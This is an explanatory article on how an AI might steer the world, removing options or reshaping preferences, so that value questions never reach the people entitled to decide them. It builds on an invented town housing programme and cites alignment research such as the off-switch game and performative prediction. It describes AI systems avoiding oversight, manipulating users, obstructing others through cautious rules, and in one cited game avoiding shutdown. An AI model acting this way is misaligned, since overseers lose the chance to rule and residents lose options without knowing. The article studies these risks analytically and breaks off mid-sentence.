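# Steering the world toward situations an AI's existing objective already covers

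## Objectives with gaps, and why an AI might ask people to fill them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues an objective will sooner or later meet a case that the objective does not settle. It can ask people to decide the case, or it can steer the world toward situations that its existing objective already covers, so that such cases stop arising. For example, it could remove the option that raised the question, or change what people want until nobody raises it. Such steering is a concern in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. No known experiment shows the whole pattern in a deployed system. The reasons to take it seriously come from arguments, toy models, simulations and field results, each of which bears on part of the pattern.

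### What an objective is, and where it runs out

An optimizing system's objective is whatever it uses to rank outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores, the objective is a reward function, which gives a value to every combination of a state of the world and an action. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their objectives less directly. A developer writes a document of principles, called a constitution or model specification, and uses it to decide which of the model's answers training should reinforce.

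People write such an objective with only the cases they have thought of in mind. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score well by spinning in circles around the targets without finishing the race. The reward function assigned a value to circling, as it did to everything else, but nobody had chosen that value with circling in mind. A gap in a reward function can be harder to see than a missing clause in a written rule, because the function still returns a value for cases nobody considered.

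Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compare AI objectives to contracts. A buyer might agree to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The agreement looks complete, yet neither party meant it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Economists have long held that nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. People fail to imagine some contingencies, find others too expensive to work out, and cannot describe others in terms a court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each reason in AI design and conclude that flawed reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need to specify the right reward for every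 possible pair of input and output.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked directly for gaps in objectives. They used language models to generate more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user who presents to a board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of scores across models. On more than 70,000 of the requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

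They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification for them. All five failed on the same request 1.1% of the time in a random sample, and 5.1% of the time on requests where their answers strongly disagreed. When five quite different answers all break the rules, the most likely cause is a problem in the rules, and the researchers did find principles that contradicted each other in such cases. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the specification gave no basis for choosing between them. Pairs of the three language models used as judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same principle differently.

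These counts do not measure how often gaps turn up in ordinary use, because the researchers built every request to provoke a conflict. The answering models and the judges also date from 2025 or earlier. The counts still show that a long and careful specification can leave a great deal open. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the annotators who rank a model's answers for training, and the training algorithms, end up settling conflicts between principles with substantial discretion. Nobody has asked the people whose values are at stake how to settle them.

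Strong optimization makes matters worse, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The law now has a broader form, in which a measure that tracked a goal well stops tracking it under pressure. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who selects for a high value of a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If the proxy is M = G + E, where G is the goal and E is the error, a mild search for high M may turn up mostly cases with high G, but a powerful search can reach the rare cases where E is enormous. For example, a trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of litter they collect may teach them to tear the litter into smaller pieces. Charlie Steiner, who uses that example in *Goodhart*, disputes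 the usual assumption that a definite G exists. He argues that there are several acceptable ways to model what a person wants, and that they agree well enough in familiar surroundings, but an optimizer can push the world into states where they stop agreeing.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls this kind of breakdown model splintering, in which a concept that fits one setting no longer fits another. Franklin and colleagues, a group that includes Armstrong, illustrate it with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together, so people could check whichever was easiest. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking around the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest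 transplant surgeons. The usual remedy was to redefine death as brain death, but a technology that repaired brains would force another revision. According to the primer, all human concepts outside mathematics are bundles of correlated features, and so are liable to splinter.

A little notation helps here. Let D be the set of past cases, and let r₁ and r₂ be two ways of scoring outcomes that agree on every case in D. One counts stopped hearts as deaths and the other counts dead brains. While the world keeps producing cases like those in D, an AI cannot tell which of the two its designers meant, and has no need to. A *covered situation* is one in which the AI's existing objective already settles which outcome is better. In these terms, every reasonably simple scoring that fits D ranks the outcomes the same way. (Without the word "simple" no situation would qualify, because one can always invent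 a scoring that makes an arbitrary exception of the next case.)

Heart surgery lies outside the covered situations because r₁ and r₂ disagree about it. The AI can resolve some of these disagreements by learning a fact, such as whether the patient can recover, but others remain even when it knows all the facts. A *value question* is a question about what people want, or ought to want, that the AI's objective does not settle.

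In the case of death, the designers could have answered if somebody had asked them. In Armstrong's thought experiment in *Beyond the human training distribution*, they could not have. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximise its stock value, using examples of good and bad decisions by human executives. Suppose the AI avoids obvious failures, such as hacking the stock ticker, and instead turns the company over to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public recoils, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. The shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, which bring them prestige, listen supportively, and manage their social media accounts very well.

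In the story, share price and benefit to shareholders used to move together, but the AI has sent the price to zero while benefiting the shareholders in another way. Armstrong regards this as unexpected but morally unsurprising, since one can try to value the teddies and compare that with the lost shares. It is harder to decide whether anyone should make such creatures at all. That question lies outside the AI's training examples and outside anything most people have thought about. Armstrong says he needs more time and information, and that he could decide either way.

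He describes human values in such cases as under-defined but not undefined. People still judge strange new cases by analogy with pets, servants or earlier disputes over human tissue, and their judgements are seldom absurd. For example, hardly anyone concludes that an executive ought to hack the ticker. But the verdict can depend on which analogy comes to mind first and how the person heard about the case. Someone answering such a question is partly making up their mind, whereas a patient telling a doctor about an allergy is reporting something already fixed.

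### Asking for a ruling

One response is to leave such questions open when building the system and have people decide them as they arise. A *ruling* is an answer to a value question from the people entitled to give it, who could be a user, a court or an elected council, depending on the matter.

The AI keeps the various scorings that fit its past cases and, before acting, compares how they rank its available plans. It goes ahead if they agree, but if they disagree over a matter of value, it describes the case to the people entitled to decide and waits for their ruling. It then adds the ruling to its past cases and discards the scorings that conflict with it. Disagreement among several judges is a usable signal that the AI should ask. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea in their stress tests, where they treated divergence between models as a sign of trouble in the specification.

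Human institutions already work this way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the parties to a contract sometimes leave out terms they could write, because they expect to know more later. They plan to renegotiate, or they count on an adjudicator with better information to fill the gap. Franklin and colleagues observe that parliaments spend a significant part of their legal work clarifying concepts when novel situations arise. Leaving gaps in an AI's objective has the same appeal, because a council ruling on a real case can see details that the designers had to guess at years earlier. But the system then goes into use with an unfinished objective, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the risk of releasing it in that state as a separate question.

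Asking people has limits. An AI can raise a question only if it notices one, and it won't if every scoring it considers shares the same blind spot. The wording of the question can also bias the answer, for the reasons Armstrong gives. And there can be too many questions to ask. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, whose most ordinary plans have strange side effects. The cheapest company it could found might hire someone who then spends the salary on making teddies. It could not refer every consequence of that sort to a committee. Armstrong concludes that such a system must learn to extend values to new cases roughly as people do. People could still rule on the important questions under this approach, but they could not answer all of them.

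People may also prefer that some questions never arise. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong proposes that an AI should start by penalising situations in which the concepts behind a strong preference no longer apply clearly. His example is a race of beings created to enjoy servitude. Once they exist, freeing them seems pointless, and it is unclear whether anyone should alter their desires. It would be better to avoid the problem by building robots without consciousness. The penalty is a default that other preferences can outweigh. Armstrong himself mentions older ideas about sexuality that used to go together and no longer do, a change that people may well endorse on reflection.

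### A town's housing programme

The same choice could come up in ordinary administration. In an invented example, an AI runs a town's housing programme, deciding what to build, advising applicants and allocating homes. Its objective covers cost, safety and waiting time for families and for single people. Then four friends apply together for a four-bedroom house. The objective does not specify whether a group of unrelated adults counts as a household, so the friends could belong in the queue for large homes or be treated as four single applicants for small flats. The AI can look up how many such groups live in the town and what a large house costs to run, but those facts do not settle whether the town ought to treat friends as it treats a family.

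The programme can ask the council to fill the gap in its objective. It can also stop offering large homes, or build only identical small flats, so that groups have nothing to apply for. Or it can advise each applicant until nobody wants to live as a group. All these options bring the programme back to cases that its objective covers, and asking has drawbacks, such as delay.

Suppose the council rules that adults who share a lease and a kitchen are a household. The four friends join the queue for a house, and so does the next group. Residents who dislike the rule know whom to complain to, and a later council can repeal it. Suppose instead that the AI builds only one-person flats. Groups stop applying, costs and waiting times look good, and the councillors never learn there was a decision to make. The AI has learned nothing about what the town wants. If four more friends ask for a house next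 year, the objective still won't specify whether they are a household, and the town will have no house to offer them.

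## What counts as steering, and when an optimizer would prefer it to asking

An AI is steering if it builds only one-person flats so that groups stop applying. But a careless clerk or a forecast that gradually fulfilled itself could leave a town with the same flats, also without anyone raising the question of households. Those faults need different remedies, so a narrow definition of steering is useful.

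### A definition

An AI's action is steering if it meets three conditions:

1. A value question would probably have arisen without the action.
2. The action makes the question less likely to arise.
3. The AI chose the action at least partly for that effect.

In the town, the four friends' application makes other group applications likely, and building only small flats would prevent them. Whether the AI chose the flats for that effect depends on how it compared its plans. If its score drops whenever an application waits for a council ruling, and the small flats came out ahead because they avoided the wait, the AI was steering. If the small flats came out ahead because they were the cheapest to build, and would have done so even if group applications caused no delay, the loss of those applications is a side effect.

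Residents lose the same houses either way, but the two systems would behave differently if a builder later offered large houses at the price of flats. The AI that was only minimizing cost would accept. The steering AI would still have a reason to keep groups from applying, and might find another way to do it.

An AI can choose an action for its effect without having anything like a human intention. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a test that uses only a diagram of causes, with arrows running from the AI's decision through other variables to its score. The AI has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if choosing its influence on that variable, separately from all its other effects, would change the expected score under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision,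 through the variable, to the score. In the town, a path runs from the building plan through group applications to waiting times. If the score measured construction cost alone, no path to it would run through applications, and any effect on them would be a side effect.

The diagram can rule out an incentive, but a path in it shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires the analyst to know what causes what.

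Steering, as defined here, is not necessarily wrong. An AI that followed Armstrong's advice to avoid creating a race that enjoys servitude would meet all three conditions, and many people would approve. The question of when steering is legitimate needs separate treatment.

### Behaviour that resembles steering

An AI can ignore a question that has arisen. For example, the friends apply for a house, and the programme files them as four single people without telling anyone. This settles the matter by default, but their application is still on record and they can complain. If the AI had steered instead, there would be no application on record.

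The programme can also influence the answer, for example by referring the case to the council with a report that dwells on noisy tenants and leaves out everything else. The council still rules, and residents who distrust the report can ask for another vote. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a process for learning an objective *riggable* if its expected result depends on what the AI does, a problem with its own literature. Persuading councillors once the case is before them influences the answer, but persuading applicants not to live together is steering, because it keeps the case from reaching the council.

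Tampering with the reward signal changes the measurement but not the situation. For example, the programme could edit its records to show that it had housed the four friends. They would still have nowhere to live, and an auditor who compared the records with the town would discover the fraud. An auditor who checked a steering AI would find that waiting times really had fallen.

The hardest case to separate from steering is drift that nobody's objective favours. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a forecasting model predicts low demand for large houses, so the town builds fewer. Fewer groups then apply, and next year's forecast is lower still. The model's objective doesn't favour this decline. Engineers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on new data, and Perdomo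 and colleagues prove conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. That model is accurate about the outcomes that follow from acting on its own predictions, but this can be true even if the town has no large houses and the model correctly predicts that nobody will apply for one.

Drift can turn into steering without any change to the objective. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines systems whose own behaviour changes the cases they later encounter. An incentive to cause such changes is *hidden* if the system behaves as though it did not exist. A different learning algorithm or training routine can reveal the incentive, and the system then starts to cause deliberately the changes it used to cause by accident.

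### Two ways to improve a score

The difference between learning and steering has an exact form in the theory of prediction. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, consider a firm that is about to replace its current predictive model, φ, with a new one, θ. People behave one way under φ and may behave another way under θ. Write R(φ, θ) for the average error that θ makes about people as they behave under φ. After the switch, the firm will face the error R(θ, θ), which splits into two parts:

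R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The firm reduces R(φ, θ) by learning, which means fitting the model better to people as they are. The part in brackets is the change in error that comes from people's reaction to the new model, and the firm can make it negative by steering them. Suppose a housing model would misjudge 20 out of 100 applicants as they behave today. After a year of its advice, applicants have become more alike and it misjudges only 5. R(φ, θ) is 0.20, and steering has reduced the error by 0.15. Someone who saw only the final accuracy of 95% would probably attribute it to learning.

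Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could reward creators for consistency, which would make their videos' popularity easier to predict. They add that the same distinction applies to objectives other than accuracy. Their argument is mathematical and does not show that any platform does this.

In decision theory, a variable has *value of information* if observing it before the decision would raise the best expected score the AI can get, and *value of control* if being able to set it would raise that score. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, value of information applies only to variables that the decision cannot affect. Value of control applies even to variables the AI has no power to change. For example, a recommender might gain from controlling the opinions its users held before they arrived, but it cannot do so. An instrumental control incentive requires both that control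 would be useful and that the AI can exercise it.

The housing programme could score higher by learning the council's present view of what counts as a household, so that view has value of information. It could also score higher by changing the number of groups that apply, which it can do through what it builds, so that number has value of control. An optimizer compares the two by their effect on its score, so a point gained through control counts the same as a point gained by finding something out.

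### The choice in numbers

An invented example shows when an optimizer would prefer steering to asking. The housing programme must choose between two designs for a new building. The right design is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0, and which is right depends on whether the town ought to treat friends as a household. The AI considers both answers equally likely, so a guess is worth 5 on average.

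Asking the council subtracts 2 for delay and staff time, but the AI then picks the right design, for a total of 8. Alternatively, it can withdraw large homes from its list, which subtracts 1. With no groups applying, a building of small flats suits every applicant the score counts, so the AI scores 10 − 1 = 9. Residents who would have lived together lose 6, which the score leaves out, so steering is worth 9 − 6 = 3 to people.

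| Choice | AI's score | Loss the score omits | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask the council | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Steer | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The AI's favourite option is the worst one for the town. Residents would have done better if it had tossed a coin.

More generally, let V be the value of the right design, c the cost of asking, k the cost of steering, and L the *uncounted loss*, meaning what people lose without the AI's objective registering it. On the AI's score, asking is worth V − c and steering V − k. As long as both beat guessing, the AI steers when

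k < c.

But steering is worth V − k − L to people, so it is better for them than asking only when

k + L < c.

The AI therefore makes the wrong choice when c is between k and k + L. In the example, c is 2, which is between 1 and 7.

An AI that steers is not always doing harm. Suppose hardly anyone in the town minds living alone, and L is only 0.5. Then k + L is 1.5, which is less than 2, so steering is worth 8.5 to people and asking is worth 8. Holding a council meeting about households would be a greater loss to residents than going without the missing houses. However, the AI's score is 9 whether residents lose 6 or 0.5, so it can't use the score to tell the two towns apart.

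The objective can prevent the bad choice by counting only part of the loss. If it counts a fraction w of L, the AI steers when k + wL < c. With a loss of 6, any w above one sixth makes it ask. The required fraction rises with the cost of asking. If a ruling cost 4 instead of 2, w would have to exceed one half, even though asking would still be much better for the residents.

### What the argument assumes

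Four conditions must hold for an AI to steer when it should have asked: asking has some drawback for the AI, the AI can change which cases arise, its objective omits or underweights the loss, and it takes account of later effects. No known study has measured c, k and L together for a deployed system.

The easiest point to accept is that asking takes effort. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn a reward function by asking a person questions. Earlier methods chose the questions whose answers were most uncertain, without considering how hard those questions were to answer. A council faces the same burden on a larger scale when it holds meetings and consultations.

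An answer can also leave the AI worse off by its own objective. If there is an even chance that the council will require a design worth 3 less to the AI, asking is worth only 6.5, and the AI would give up as much as 3.5 to avoid asking.

The choice between steering and asking also depends on how often the costs recur. If one ruling settles twenty similar applications, asking costs 2 in total, while talking twenty groups out of applying costs 20, at the earlier figure of 1 each. Even an AI with no concern for the residents' loss would then ask. Steering becomes the better option for the AI if each group differs enough to need its own ruling, because the council's time then costs 40, while withdrawing large homes is still a one-time cost. Steering is therefore most attractive when one lasting change to the surroundings replaces many separate questions.

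The ability to change which cases arise varies greatly between systems. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power*, P, as the largest average change in people's behaviour or characteristics that any of its available actions can produce. They prove a limit on what steering can add:

error from learning alone ≤ lowest error achievable with steering + 4λP

Here λ measures how sharply the error responds to changes in people. A firm with no power over people gains nothing from steering and does best by fitting its model to them as they are. In Hardt and colleagues' idealised market, competition between just two firms that offer perfect substitutes drives each firm's power to zero. A monopoly can have a lot of power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Hardt and colleagues also propose estimating a lower bound on power in practice by swapping the first two items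 on a screen and measuring how people's choices change.

A programme that controls all of a town's public housing is like the monopoly, and it too would lose power if residents could easily rent large houses elsewhere. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours has little influence over who applies for what.

Omitted losses are harder to check for in advance, because anyone who knew about a loss could have included it in the objective. The best reason to expect omissions is Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with incomplete contracts. But the argument holds only if the omission is also large enough to matter. If the objective counted the full loss, the AI would steer only when k + L was less than c, and in those cases steering leaves people better off.

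A score that includes residents' satisfaction would pick up some complaints, but it could miss friends who moved to another town or who never applied because the brochure listed only flats. Steering can shrink the group whose dissatisfaction a survey would have measured.

The need to look ahead is clearest in a toy model from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). An AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. Over two steps the ratings cancel out. Over any longer period exposure scores higher than leaving him alone, so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will expose him from the start. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues find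 that it can create other incentives to influence people.

A system may come to act on later effects even though its designers gave it a short-term objective. In one experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a learner forecasts two random numbers each round, and the best forecast for both is always zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes constant in the next round. The learner can thus do slightly worse now to make its world more predictable later.

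This behaviour appeared when the experimenters trained several learners side by side and, at short intervals, replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. It did not appear under ordinary training. Each learner still trained only on the current round, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier forecasts had made that round easy. The task is tiny and involves no people, but it shows that a one-step objective does not rule out behaviour that improves later results.

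### Would an uncertain AI ask anyway?

The strongest objection to the argument is that it relies on a badly designed AI. The housing programme treats its score as the truth about what residents want. A better system would treat the score as incomplete evidence, so it would have a reason to ask before removing something residents might value.

Researchers study such systems as *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI share a payoff but only the person knows what it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind the approach. The AI's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

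Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out what follows in a simple case. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, a rational person lets it proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, and its advantage over the best alternative is

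Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value. This advantage is never negative. Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, as is switching off, but waiting is worth 5 because the person blocks the plan whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a standard theorem in decision theory, that the expected value of information is never negative.

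The same reasoning applies to the housing programme. Let q be the probability it assigns to residents losing 6 if large homes disappeared. Steering is now worth 9 − 6q to it and asking is worth 8, so it prefers to ask whenever q exceeds one sixth. At even odds, steering is worth 6.

The AI can also ask about the loss. At q = 0.1, steering looks slightly better than a full ruling, at 8.4 against 8. But if a quick survey could reveal whether residents cared, the AI would request a ruling when they did and steer when they did not. That plan is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.9 before accounting for the survey, so the survey is worthwhile if running it reduces the value by less than 0.5. The designers don't need to have estimated the loss correctly, as long as the AI considers the loss likely enough to be worth checking while the houses still exist.

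This would remove much of the incentive to steer, but only if the loss is among the possibilities the AI considers. Suppose its every hypothesis about residents' preferences is a weighting of cost, safety and waiting time. The AI may be very uncertain about the weights and ask about them often. But none of these hypotheses gives any weight to living with friends, so q is zero, and steering scores 9 under all of them. When the friends protest, the AI can interpret the protest only as a complaint about cost, safety or delay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

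Even if an AI's list of possibilities includes the right one, confidence in another can leave it little reason to ask. If the robot in the off-switch game is 99% sure that its plan is worth +10 rather than −10, the advantage of waiting falls from 5 to 0.1. The game doesn't count the demand on the person's attention, but in a town, an advantage of 0.1 would seldom justify a meeting. Designers cannot solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warranted produced less value for its user, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

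Steering can also make asking worthless. Before the programme builds anything, knowing the right answer about households would raise its expected payoff from 5 to 10, so the answer is worth 5. Once the town contains only one-person flats and the AI can build nothing else, it will do the same thing whichever way the council rules. The answer is then worth nothing, and an AI that calculates this correctly won't ask. A far-sighted AI would count this loss before building, so the point does not defeat the objection by itself. It matters when the AI has underestimated the loss, because building then removes both its reason to ask and the applications that might have exposed the mistake.

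*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a related trade-off in statistical learning between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, the people in the system's data behave as it predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The programme would be in that position if everyone who wanted a shared house had stopped dealing with it and the remaining applicants all seemed content with small flats.

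Other work questions whether uncertainty leads to deference. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that did might not learn people's actual preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI has information that the person lacks, and in optimal play it sometimes avoids being switched off even when the person is perfectly rational. Allowing limited communication between the two can even make the AI defer less. These results concern off switches, but a council that depends on the programme for information about housing would be in a similar position to the person in the game.

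The off-switch game also assumes that the person can tell whether the plan is good. Councillors who have never considered whether friends can be a household may still be making up their minds. Asking them could start a debate that produces an answer, which the game doesn't model. An AI that values a ruling only as a report of existing preferences would undervalue that debate, and might avoid asking because it expected the councillors to have no definite view.

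Such systems are difficult to build. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because the decision problems become intractable as the environment grows. The theory of learning through repeated interaction is also recent. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they call the first provably efficient algorithms for a version of the game in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

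## Narrowing options and making surroundings uniform

An AI that treats its objective as incomplete has reason to be careful in unfamiliar situations, and engineers usually regard this caution as a safeguard. However, a rule that penalizes unfamiliarity can favour both staying out of such situations and preventing them from arising.

### Cautious agents

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a robot to notice when its instructions do not cover a case. In the paper's example, a designer called Alice wants a robot called Rob to cross a grid to a target quickly, while staying off the grass and avoiding lava. She tests her reward function on a grid without lava, so she never finds out whether the function handles lava correctly.

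Rob does not take the function literally. It assumes that Alice chose a function that led to good behaviour, by her own standards, on the grid she was looking at. It then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Alice's reward function kept Rob off the grass, so a true reward that penalizes grass explains her choice of function better than one that favours it. Two candidates that differ only about lava explain her choice equally well, so Rob stays uncertain about lava, and a risk-averse planner goes around it. Such a planner can, for example, maximize its worst-case reward, one of several methods that *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists. In simulated tests, Rob avoided the lava even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on raw observations.

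The method has two limits. It needs a prior over possible true rewards, so Rob cannot consider a reward that the prior rules out, according to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). It also assumes that Alice's function was right for the grid she tested it on, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).

Rob's detour harms nobody, but the same reasoning has different results in the invented town, where the housing programme has never dealt with a shared house. Suppose the programme assigns equal probability to two scorings. Both give a block of flats 6, but one gives a shared house 14 and the other gives it 0. The shared house averages 7, more than the flats. A planner that chooses by the worst case compares 0 with 6 and builds the flats.

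Such a planner won't ask the council either. Suppose asking reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If the council favours shared houses, the programme ends up with a value of 13. Otherwise it builds flats and ends up with 5. The average is 9, so a planner that goes by averages would ask. But this planner goes by the worst case, which is 5, less than the 6 it can get by building flats without asking. As long as a familiar option is available, a planner of this kind never asks when asking reduces the value. Milder forms of risk aversion could still favour asking.

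Designers can try to make asking for help the cautious choice. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained agents to identify handwritten digits. An agent received a reward of 1 for naming the right digit and 0 for naming a wrong one. It could also choose an eleventh action, which the researchers describe as asking for help, and always receive 0.25. The researchers then showed the agents pictures of clothing and letters without telling them the reward for any action.

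The agents used 2,000 neural networks, each trained to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions were similar for digits but could differ for a shoe. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew 20 of the networks and improved its choices against the least favourable one. When it decided about one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters, but on only about 2% of ordinary digits. Most of the letters it did not ask about looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". An agent that used a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing.

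Nobody answers these requests, though. The eleventh action gives a guaranteed reward of 0.25, and the agent learns nothing about shoes by choosing it. The agent would have had just as much reason to choose an action that replaced the shoe with a digit if that action had given the same reward. This kind of caution is a preference for a guaranteed reward, and the designers decide whether the agent gets that reward by asking a person or by making the world more familiar.

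### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a stronger guarantee for an idealized agent with a mentor, who could be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of world-models, which predict observations and rewards, and gives more weight to those that have predicted well.
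2. It selects the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, for example 0.95.
3. It looks for the plan with the best worst case, meaning the highest expected reward under whichever selected model is least favourable to that plan.
4. Before acting, it estimates what the mentor would earn, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to their weights. If that estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

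Take any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will probably never be the one to choose the action that makes E happen for the first time. The probability that it keeps to this for its whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the weight that the agent gives at the outset to one especially gloomy model. This model matches the real world exactly until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before E can count against the gloomy model compared with the true one. If β is high enough to keep the gloomy model in the selection, any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent will then choose something else, or leave the choice to the mentor if every option is equally bad.

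The designers do not need to describe the disaster in advance, which is the main attraction of the result. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 gives a probability of at least 99%, whereas a β of 0.95 gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the agent's models include the true world and that the agent can carry out its computations, but those computations are infeasible for any rich set of models.

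Over time, the probability that the agent defers to its mentor falls to zero. The agent defers when the mentor might get considerably more reward than the agent could safely get alone. As it gathers experience, its selected models come to predict the results of its own behaviour accurately, and its reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, so deferring no longer offers an advantage in reward. The agent would still defer in a situation so strange that every option has a worst-case reward of zero, but under the paper's assumptions this happens only a finite number of times.

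Deferring to a mentor also differs from requesting a ruling. When the agent defers, the mentor acts, and the agent learns what the mentor does and what follows. The agent would stop deferring once it could earn as much reward by itself, even if the town had as many undecided value questions after ten years as on the first day.

### Whether the guarantee protects other people's options

The guarantee gives residents some protection. If the town has never been without large homes, the disappearance of the last one would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic programme would probably not cause it. Cohen and Hutter also show that such an event would very probably not help the agent achieve anything else.

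This protection covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the officials mentoring the programme once withdrew all large homes for a year to save money, the guarantee no longer prevents the programme from doing the same.

The programme can also narrow people's options by doing ordinary things more often. In an example from the paper, a mentor chooses heads or tails at every step by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter see this as good because the agent has improved on its mentor. But suppose the officials built flats and large homes equally often, and the programme scored higher for building flats. It could then build mostly flats while always following an example the officials had set.

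The agent's pessimism can give it a reason to obstruct other people. In the gloomy model, rewards stop after E, whoever causes it. If E is the first group of friends moving into a council house, the agent has reason to avoid causing this itself and to stop others from causing it. It is unlikely to use unprecedented means, but it could reject the group's application, which housing offices do routinely. This follows from the decision rule, but nobody has demonstrated it in a working agent.

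An agent limits itself if it declines to do something that others remain free to do. When Rob walks around the lava, anyone else can still cross it. An agent limits others if people lose something they could have done without the agent, as they would if Rob filled in the lava or fenced it off. A rule that scores only the state of the world does not distinguish between the two, because a grid on which nobody meets lava looks the same either way.

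Whether a refusal limits others depends partly on how much power the agent has over them, so designers can't tell from the agent's rules alone whether its caution is harmless.

### Penalties that hold the world still

Several experiments show agents limiting others because of a safety measure. A *side-effect penalty* is supposed to stop an agent from breaking things that its task does not mention, such as a vase standing in its way. The designers choose a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with, and subtract a penalty for departing from it:

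total reward = task reward − weight × distance from the baseline

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, which works well if the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulation, the sushi environment, to show what happens when other things change too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, moving one square after each of the agent's actions, and the person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

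Under two of the three distance measures they tested, the agent removed the sushi. This is *interference*: the agent prevents a change that would have happened without it, because its objective penalizes change. One of the two measures, relative reachability, looks at every possible state of the world and averages how much harder it has become to reach:

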